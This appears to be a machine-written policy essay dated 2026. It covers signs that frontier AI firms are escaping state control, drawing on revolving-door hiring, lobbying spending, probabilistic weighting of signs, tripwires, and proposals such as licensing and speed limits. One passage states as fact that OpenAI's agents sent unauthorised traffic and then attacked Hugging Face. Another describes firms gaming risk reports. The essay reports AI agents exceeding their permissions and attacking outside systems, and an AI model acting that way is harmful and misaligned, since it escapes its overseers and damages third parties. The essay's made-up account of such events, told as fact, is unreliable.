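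In a 2010 column, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated that lobbyists' revenue fell by 20 per cent, or $177,000 a year, when a senator they were connected to left office. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) notes that revenue also dropped sharply in a small group of cases where the departure was unexpected, which makes it less likely that the lobbyists were already losing clients for other reasons.

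The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after their old bosses left office, so they were selling much more than a tie to one politician. The study measures what clients paid, not whether they got what they wanted from Congress. For an AI firm, the findings suggest that former officials' connections are worth most while their old bosses are in power.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides more direct evidence that officials favour future employers. It examines American patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent and often later work for the law firms that file applications. The data covered over 10,000 examiners and more than a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms, according to the patent attorneys Boult.

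Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting examiners, as one would expect if the hope of a job was influencing decisions. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since they made broader claims and later patents cited them less often. This makes it hard to argue that the examiners were simply recognising better applications.

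The evidence from bank regulation is more reassuring. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares two explanations for why banks hire regulators. More regulators should leave for banks when enforcement is lax if banks are rewarding favours, and when it is strict if banks want people who understand the rules.

Lucca and colleagues collected the careers of more than 35,000 current and former regulators from a professional networking site. According to Cochrane's (2014) summary, about 10 per cent moved between regulation and industry, in either direction, each year. During periods of intense enforcement, more people left regulation, and even more joined it. Lucca and colleagues conclude that this fits "regulatory schooling", in which officials gain expertise that banks value, better than an exchange of favours.

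This result weakens the assumption that a regulator who joins a bank must have been soft on it. But the study measures overall flows of staff, not individual decisions, so it could miss favours by a minority of officials. The schooling explanation also raises some concern, because officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules benefit when the rules are complicated.

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) suggests that the results may differ because the agencies do. AI testing is like patent examination because officials make technical judgements that few outsiders can check, and the firms are recruiting heavily. It is like bank regulation because the expertise is scarce and valuable in itself. AI testers also usually work in teams, which would make it harder for one tester to favour a firm unnoticed.

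Nobody could currently repeat the patent study on AI testers. Tabakovic and Wollmann had over a million decisions to compare, whereas CAISI had completed just over 40 assessments by May 2026. Even if its staff were as lenient as the patent examiners, there would be too few assessments to detect it. Agencies therefore have to rely on recusal records and on second opinions from evaluators with no tie to the firm.

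### Pay and staffing at the testing bodies

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each in salary, benefits and office expenses, with nothing left for computing. Most federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000, while leading AI firms advertise many research jobs at over $300,000, not counting shares. Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, but its job adverts in 2025 offered at most about £145,000. Both bodies depend on people willing to earn far less than they could elsewhere, so anyone who leaves is hard to replace.

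Some testing staff have come from the firms. Britain's institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. In the United States, Collin Burns lasted less than a week as director of CAISI in 2026, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

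His successor, Chris Fall, came from the research organisation MITRE and resigned in July after three months. An official said the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NDTV also notes that CAISI was not listed as a participant in Gold Eagle, a White House programme for reporting software flaws.

The White House was losing technical advisers too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks had left for the president's science council, that Sriram Krishnan would leave by the end of the month and that Thomas Lind, a senior adviser on cyber policy, planned to leave. None is known to have left for a frontier AI firm, so a count of such moves would miss these departures. An assessor should therefore report the total number of vacant technical posts alongside the number of people who joined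 the firm.

### The moves of 2025 and 2026

The largest public count comes from the Revolving Door Project. On 3 August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* listed 98 former senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry. Nine days later, the project's total was over 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine, according to the project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

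These totals make the warning sign look stronger than it is. The group does not want a future Democratic president to rehire these people, and its definition of the industry includes venture capital firms, consultancies and lobbying groups. It also concedes that the Trump administration may have pushed some officials out. A new president replaces about 4,000 political appointees, who all need new jobs. The 36 who went to OpenAI and Anthropic would be at most 0.9 per cent of those appointees.

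Some individual moves are more informative than the total. OpenAI hired Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, both senior people from the Commerce Department office that funded chip factories. It also hired Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker from the Defense Department, and Mulligan now runs its national security partnerships with the government.

The table lists other moves, including some that an assessor should leave out.

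| Person | Government role | Role at the firm | Count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI | Anthropic staff, 2025 | Yes. She ran the testing office |
| Tarun Chhabra | Coordinator for technology at the National Security Council | Anthropic staff, 2025 | Yes |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser, 2025 | Head of a new policy team at OpenAI, July 2026 | Yes |
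| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, for Britain |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic director, February 2026 | No. He left office five years earlier |
| George Osborne | British chancellor until 2016 | OpenAI executive | No |

The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* describes Kelly's and Chhabra's moves. Kelly's is the most relevant to state control. But she left after a change of president, and one departure does not show that many testers are leaving. Neither government seems to publish how many of its AI testers join the firms they test.

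Dean Ball helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) says he will work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. It describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government. Financial News (2026) gives July as his start date and also mentions Sunak's role. It reports that academics and policy experts worry about how this brain drain will affect future regulation.

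*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI firms have also recruited from American intelligence, including the CIA, to protect themselves from foreign spies. The government benefits if these recruits stop a rival state from stealing a model. But it may lose counterintelligence officers it needs, and a firm with its own skilled security staff depends less on the state's protection.

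These hires have not reliably won political favour. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reports that Anthropic annoyed Trump officials working on AI by hiring former Biden staff. The firm announced Liddell's appointment on 13 February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Two weeks later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The appointment may have helped in ways outsiders cannot see, but it did not prevent that order.

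### Lobbying spending

Lobbying figures show how hard a firm is trying to influence officials, and federal law requires firms to report them every quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported record figures in each quarter of 2026 so far.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Second | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| Third | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

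The figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia spent $2.15 million in the third quarter, which brings the three companies' total to $5.79 million.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using a tax-code definition of lobbying while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. Fees to outside lobbying firms may also explain some of it. A company's own figure normally includes those fees already, so adding them separately would usually count them twice.

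Other technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter, and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, close to Meta's $1 for every $9,000 a year earlier, so by that standard its spending is normal for a large technology company.

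Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that spending doesn't show whether a company got what it wanted. Lobbying filings are more useful for showing which subjects a company lobbied on and whom it contacted. For example, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and contacted the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. An assessor could check whether any of the people making such contacts used to work in the office they contacted.

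Some influence never appears in the filings. Harrison Fields, a White House deputy press secretary until August 2025, has worked for Anthropic as a consultant, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. He says he is not on its staff and does not lobby for it, so he would have no reason to register as a lobbyist. The article gives conflicting start dates of 2024 and 2025. If 2024 is correct, he began working for the firm before his latest White House job, but that date may be a mistake. An assessor should confirm dates with the firm before deciding whether someone moved from government to the firm or the other way.

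### When the moves would point to lost control

Nearly every large company hires former officials, so an AI firm's doing so is little evidence that it is moving beyond its government's control. Some of these hires make the firm easier to govern. A lawyer who worked on export controls in government can explain what an order requires and persuade the firm's managers to take it seriously. When officials need an answer in a crisis, it also helps to have someone at the firm who understands their problem and has a security clearance.

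PBS quotes a call for a lifetime ban on regulators working for the financial institutions they have regulated. It also quotes Seru's reply that the revolving door is not in itself to blame for ineffective regulation. Chicago Booth reports that he and his co-authors also fear such limits would make it harder to recruit able regulators. The pay gap makes this risk greater for AI testers. A shorter ban on former testers representing the firm before their old office would block the most obvious abuse and deter fewer recruits.

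The worrying pattern begins when the office that tests or regulates the firm loses technical staff, mostly to that firm, faster than it can replace them. The office then starts to depend on the firm, for example by accepting its test results instead of running its own tests, or by letting former colleagues at the firm interpret the results. Finally, the office drops or softens demands it would once have made. This sequence would be much stronger evidence of lost control than any number of policy hires, although regulatory capture could produce it too.

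The known moves of 2025 and 2026 do not fit this pattern. Most involved people in policy, national security or government sales, many of whom were leaving after a change of president anyway. CAISI is weak, but the known causes are politics and a small budget rather than recruitment by the firms. The main uncertainty is its ordinary testers, whose moves rarely make the news. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing yearly counts of its technical staff, new arrivals, departures to each firm and recusals.

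## How to judge the signs together and decide what they should trigger

An assessor who has measured all five signs must still judge what they mean together. If a firm's share of national compute is rising, the government would need months to replace the firm, and the firm keeps hiring former officials, these facts look more alarming together than any one does alone. How much more alarming depends on whether they have separate causes.

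### Counting each cause once

Suppose a government starts with a 2 per cent probability that it is losing control of a firm. It then sees the firm's compute share rise (likelihood ratio 2), its own dependence on the firm grow (ratio 2) and the firm hand over only part of what a court ordered (ratio 3). All these numbers are illustrative. If the signs are independent, the ratios multiply:

odds = 2/98 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24/98, a probability of about 20 per cent.

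But a firm with a best-selling model buys more chips and also sells more to ministries, so rapid growth could explain both the compute share and the dependence. If it does, they count as one sign:

odds = 2/98 × 2 × 3 = 12/98, or about 11 per cent.

If a response would avert eight times as much harm as it caused, it would be worth making when the probability that the firm is moving beyond the government's control is above 12.5 per cent. In that case, the government would act if it counted growth twice but not if it counted it once.

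Signs often overlap only partly. The right ratio for dependence compares escaping firms with other firms, counting only those whose compute share is already rising. If 90 per cent of these firms become hard to replace whether or not they are escaping control, the ratio is 1 and dependence adds no evidence. If 90 per cent of the escaping firms and 70 per cent of the others become hard to replace, the ratio is about 1.3 and the combined probability is about 14 per cent.

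Nobody has the data to calculate these overlaps for AI firms. Assessors can instead write the most likely ordinary cause beside each sign and count only the strongest sign from each cause. For example, a firm's growth can increase its compute share, dependence on it and its hiring of officials. A dangerous new model can widen the gap between the firm's internal and public models and also make the firm slow to answer questions.

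The absence of a sign is also evidence, and an assessor who records only alarming facts will become steadily more alarmed about any firm. If a sign appears in 60 per cent of bad cases and 30 per cent of harmless ones, its absence has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 0.57, which would lower the 11 per cent to under 7 per cent.

Some pairs of signs are worse together than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. A state can cope with a wide capability gap if it has good testers, and with a shortage of testers if every model is on public sale. If it lacks good testers and some models aren't on sale, nobody in government can judge the firm's best model. An assessor should therefore calculate a probability and also check what each government lever needs in order to work, since expert staff don't make up for the lack of a substitute supplier.

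### Four explanations for the same signs

A likelihood ratio compares loss of control with all other explanations, some of which look very similar to loss of control. Under capture, the firm steers the state's decisions from within, though the state's formal powers stay intact. Under soft nationalisation, the state increasingly directs a firm that remains private. The firm may also only be growing. The matrix shows what an assessor could expect to see in each case.

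| | Loss of control | Capture | Soft nationalisation | Ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between internal and public models | Wide, and officials know little about it | Wide, and officials don't ask about it | Wide for the public but narrow for the government, which gets early access | Closes when the firm releases the model |
| Government dependence on one vendor | Long replacement time and no way to shorten it | Officials steer contracts to the firm | Deep on both sides, and the state can override the firm's terms | Rises with sales, but rivals could take over |
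| Refusal of legal demands | The firm disobeys, or officials back down for fear of the damage | Rare, because officials demand little | Rare, because the firm grants even informal requests | Lawsuits, then obedience |
| Share of compute and output | Rises despite attempts to slow it | Rises with the help of favourable rules and permits | Rises with chips and power that the state allocates | Rises with demand |
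| Officials moving into the firm | Testers leave faster than the state can replace them | People who decide about the firm hope to join it | The state places people in the firm who still answer to the state | Mostly lawyers, lobbyists and sales staff |
| What happens when the state pulls a lever | The firm does not obey, or the state dares not finish | The state doesn't pull it, or uses it on the firm's rivals | The firm gives way quickly | The firm obeys, perhaps after a court case |

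The explanations differ most in the bottom row. Suppose a regulator orders a firm to hand over its computing logs, the deadline passes, and the regulator quietly drops the matter. With invented probabilities:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of this outcome | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 70% | 1% | 15% |
| Soft nationalisation | 18% | 2% | 8% |
| Capture | 10% | 25% | 55% |
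| Loss of control | 2% | 50% | 22% |

Loss of control is now eleven times as probable as before, but capture is still more probable. To tell the two apart, someone with no tie to the firm should make the same demand. Suppose a state attorney general demands the logs in court and gets them. If that would happen in 10 per cent of cases of lost control, 90 per cent of cases of capture and 95 per cent of other cases, the probability of lost control falls to 3 per cent and that of capture rises to 67 per cent.

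American politics may soon provide such a test. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and new committee chairs could subpoena records that their predecessors never asked for. If the firms comply, any earlier silence from officials came from capture or lack of interest rather than a loss of power.

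Soft nationalisation is easiest to tell from ordinary growth when a firm gives up money at officials' request without a legal duty. OpenAI did this in June 2026 when it limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. To tell soft nationalisation from capture, an assessor should look at who wins when the firm and the government disagree. A captured government probably would not have expelled Anthropic from federal work over two contract terms, or made it withdraw two products in June.

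Big confrontations are rare, so a state should also test its control routinely with small demands. It could demand a week of computing logs from each leading firm every quarter, without notice. This would place little burden on the firms and show how quickly they comply before anything important depends on it.

### Soft nationalisation and public shareholdings

The Cairo Review expects American control over AI firms to grow in stages. In the first, visibility, firms must report on their models, computing clusters and incidents. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain access to training runs and a say over who may use the riskiest capabilities. In the third, operational integration, firms develop classified systems and the government directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails, or after a crisis.

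By this account, soft nationalisation is already under way. The evidence includes the testing agreements with CAISI, the June directive and the Anthropic engineers who work inside the National Security Agency. But the United States has only parts of each stage, and they did not arrive in order. Claude was running on classified networks before the government had a settled way to decide whether a model could be released, and much of the visibility stage is still voluntary.

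The Cairo Review lists four things that could push the government to take more control of AI firms: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The late discovery and the military dependence are also warning signs that a firm is escaping government control. Soft nationalisation may therefore be a state's response to those signs as well as a rival explanation for them. Officials can respond this way if they notice the signs while they still have effective powers over the firm.

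Public shareholdings would be another step. In early June 2026 President Trump expressed interest in government stakes in the leading AI firms, and The Cairo Review cites the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as a precedent. That stake gives the government very little control. It took about 10 per cent of Intel in August 2025 without a seat on the board, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The government's "golden share" in US Steel, from the same year, carries no claim on profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

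A passive stake could make an AI firm harder to control. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so a government with 10 per cent of the shares could not outvote them. That stake would have been worth about $175 billion at the closing price on the day the firm listed. An order that halved the share price would cost the Treasury about $87 billion, giving officials another reason not to issue it. An assessor should treat a stake as soft nationalisation only if it comes with decision rights, such as a veto over training runs.

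A state can also direct a firm too much. Beijing can steer its AI companies through model registration, public procurement and compute allocation, according to The Cairo Review, so it has little need to own them. But a company that answers mainly to officials may lose its best researchers and fall behind.

### How the watch fails

Once firms know what assessors measure, they will try to make the results look good. For example, a firm could shorten its average wait between internal use and release by publishing a minor upgrade every month while holding back its best model. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined firm to game. He notes that Anthropic already has a framework written for California's law and a separate policy it treats as the real one. Assessors can make gaming harder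 by measuring the same thing in several ways and changing some of the tests without notice.

The people who measure these signs may depend on the firm. An official who chose a vendor will be reluctant to report that replacing it would take nine months, and an agency might use the firm's own models to read the firm's reports. A body that gains nothing from the contract, such as a national audit office, should repeat a sample of the measurements.

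Other signs come early, but the people who see them don't recognise what they mean. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the firm's agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, the month the agents attacked Hugging Face. The engineers needed a rule about what such traffic should trigger. More monitoring would not have helped much, since they had already seen the traffic. Defiance of an order is much easier to recognise, but by then the state may have no good options.

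People also interpret a crisis to fit what they already believe. After the Fable 5 dispute, as The Cairo Review describes it, safety advocates had reason to find voluntary review too weak, while opponents of regulation worried about government gatekeeping. Beijing would probably see in the dispute more proof that American AI firms are part of a national-security project.

Assessors can guard against this by recording their predictions before an event. For example, they could agree to halve their estimate of the odds that the government is losing control if the firm obeys a costly order within a week. If they cannot name anything that would lower the estimate, new evidence will not help them.

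### Setting tripwires

A tripwire is a threshold, fixed in advance, that triggers an agreed response when crossed. American stock exchanges have used them for decades to halt trading without anyone having to argue during a panic about whether a fall is serious. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent in a day, again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent.

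Agreeing on a response beforehand also saves time that a government may not have. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello.

A useful tripwire needs a measurable threshold, a named authority who must act, a response proportionate to the sign and a date for review. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly ask that any claim that someone is in control be backed by a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A government could easily forget to test the stop, which for a vendor means making a trial switch to an alternative.

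The table gives examples for the United States. The thresholds are illustrative. The "who acts" column lists posts, but a real plan should also name the people who hold them.

| Sign | Threshold | Who acts | Response | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between internal and public models | Staff have used a new frontier model for 14 days and government testers still have no access | Commerce Secretary | Demand access within a week, then seek an order against using the model for AI research | Every 3 months |
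| Dependence on one vendor | Losing the vendor would leave a critical function down for more than a month | The department's chief information officer | Give the vendor no new functions, and pay for a working substitute | Every 6 months |
| Refusal of legal demands | The firm misses the deadline in a binding order | Attorney General | Ask a court for daily fines within two days, then act through the firm's cloud suppliers | Weekly until the firm obeys |
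| Share of compute and output | One firm uses more than 25 per cent of national AI compute | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Require quarterly figures, and examine exclusive deals for chips and data centres | Every year |
| Officials moving into the firm | The testing office loses a quarter of its test leaders in a year | Commerce Secretary | Publish the losses, raise pay and borrow testers from other agencies | Every 6 months |

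Most of these responses are mild because false alarms will be common. Suppose each of the five tripwires has a 10 per cent chance of going off in a given year when nothing is wrong. If they are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that a single firm will set off at least one, and a 79 per cent chance that at least one of three firms will. The chance that one harmless firm sets off two or more in a year is only 8 per cent. One alarm should therefore lead to questions, while two with separate causes could justify limits on new contracts. The exception is a missed deadline in a binding order, which deserves a strong response on its own because it is so unusual in a firm under control.

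A plan should also say what happens if the named official does nothing. The response could begin automatically unless the official gives Congress written reasons for holding it back. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June policy blueprint, has the opposite default. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would probably miss some deadlines, because its budget is only $10 million a year.

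Review dates keep thresholds current and stop temporary restrictions from becoming permanent. At each review, the response should lapse unless the official renews it and explains why.

### The proposals of late 2026

The first row of the table requires the American government to order a firm to stop using an internal model for research, but it has no clear legal power to do so. Current proposals differ mainly on whether it should have that power.

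President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The firms agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

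The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says it may later "make sense to codify these steps". The accord covers training as well as release, which the June executive order largely does not. But the accord sets no thresholds and gives the government no role in responding if an auditor finds a serious problem.

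On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a much stronger scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between progress and safeguards. Firms would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would do the testing, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

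This power would extend to internal training and use, "subject to a defined administrative process", according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that regulators could also block training or deployment when a model passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Under the speed limit, a firm would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. At Epoch's recent rate of 15 points a year, the firm's researchers would be working with AI about 2.5 to 4 points behind the firm's best model. If progress tripled, the gap would be 7 to 11 points. The wait would slow the runaway lead that Cotra fears and give testers time to study each model before it helps build the next.

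Anthropic has begun a weaker version on its own. It will wait 14 days, and it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It exempts safety research from the wait and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

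The pause may well be sensible, but it widens the gap between Anthropic's internal models and those the public can use. An assessor would have to check whether government testers have access to the internal models during the pause. Anthropic could also drop any of these measures at any time. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei himself argues that one firm abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

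The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

The memo's suggested measure is perplexity, which tests how well a model predicts text:

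perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave every one of those words a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. A better model scores lower.

The advantage of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a tripwire is that a developer can measure it during training, before anyone uses the model. But the score depends on the text, and a model that has already seen the text will score too well, so the firms would need a shared test that none of them had trained on. A small improvement in prediction could also accompany a large improvement in hacking ability.

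The memo leaves out most of what a tripwire needs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the memo does not set the first limit, specify who would check compliance, or provide for a developer that breaks the rules. It is also mainly about whether people can control AI, and a firm could escape its government's control even if AI remained under human control.

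The proposal in *Who Can Say No?* is the easiest to begin. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers, and others who fund, regulate or use their systems, to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

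To answer the last question, firms would publish how long they take to build a system and how long others take to check it. If building fell from six months to two while checking still took three, outsiders would see that checks could no longer keep up. One firm could start publishing next week without waiting for its rivals. A contract letting an outsider stop a model would come later, and then a law. The published answers would help an assessor, but they would not give a government the power to stop a dangerous training run.

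| Proposal | Who checks | Covers internal models? | Can the state stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The firm, and an auditor it works with | Yes, through the firm's own controls | No |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI, and assessors it certifies | Partly, through periodic assessments | No |
| Amodei's second essay | Government agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes |
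| Altman and Brockman's memo | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| *Who Can Say No?* | The public at first, then an independent supervisor | Yes | Not at first |

Only Amodei's proposal would clearly let the state issue a new kind of order, and it is still an outline. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws. Stanton expects the new Congress to be more willing to pass a law but the White House to be unenthusiastic.

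### Objections to a power to block models

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its fixed costs would be manageable for big developers but unworkable for the many small custom models now spreading through business. He is right that fixed costs weigh more on small firms. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million.

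A size threshold would solve most of this problem. California's frontier AI law already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. VandeHei and Allen note in reply to Sacks that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Exempting small developers would leave that danger in place, but it would hardly affect government control, because a start-up with a custom model lacks the power to defy a government.

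Sacks's suspicion about motives can also be tested. If Anthropic wanted rules mainly to hold back competitors, it should favour ones that place little burden on itself. But the power to block training would apply to Anthropic's own models, and Amodei wants states to be able to set stricter rules than federal law. OpenAI's June blueprint suits established firms better on both points, since it would override state laws on the same risks and leave decisions about release with developers. This is some evidence against Sacks's view of Amodei, though a proposal places no burden on Anthropic until it becomes law.

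Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would remove the danger of a firm with overwhelming AI if the state could enforce it. To do that, officials would have to know what firms were training in secret, so they would need much the same inspectors, reports and power to stop a training run.

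The most serious objection is that a power meant to restrain firms could end up serving the president's interests. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker relays his complaint that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

Recent events support this worry. A federal court in California found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and CAISI's staff now reportedly answer informally to the White House. A president who could stop any training run might block a critic's model and let an ally's proceed. The ally's firm would then gain the lead, and one of the dangers Forethought describes is a president with an obedient leading firm.

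Refusing to pass a law would not remove this danger, because the executive can already use export controls and procurement against a firm. In the Fable 5 case, The Cairo Review found that officials and companies seemed to be improvising the decision. A statute that carefully limited the power could restrict the president more than the present arrangement does.

The law should allow officials to stop a model but not to take it over or change what it will do. A stop order gives the government no new AI capability, whereas Hegseth was seeking one when he threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Different people should set the thresholds, run the tests and issue the orders, and the thresholds should be the same for every firm.

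Courts should be able to review an order within days. American judges can already issue emergency restraining orders without hearing the other side, but these normally expire after 14 days unless a judge extends them. An emergency order against a model could work the same way. Officials could then act quickly against a dangerous model, but a president who wanted to keep a rival's model blocked for longer would have to convince a judge.
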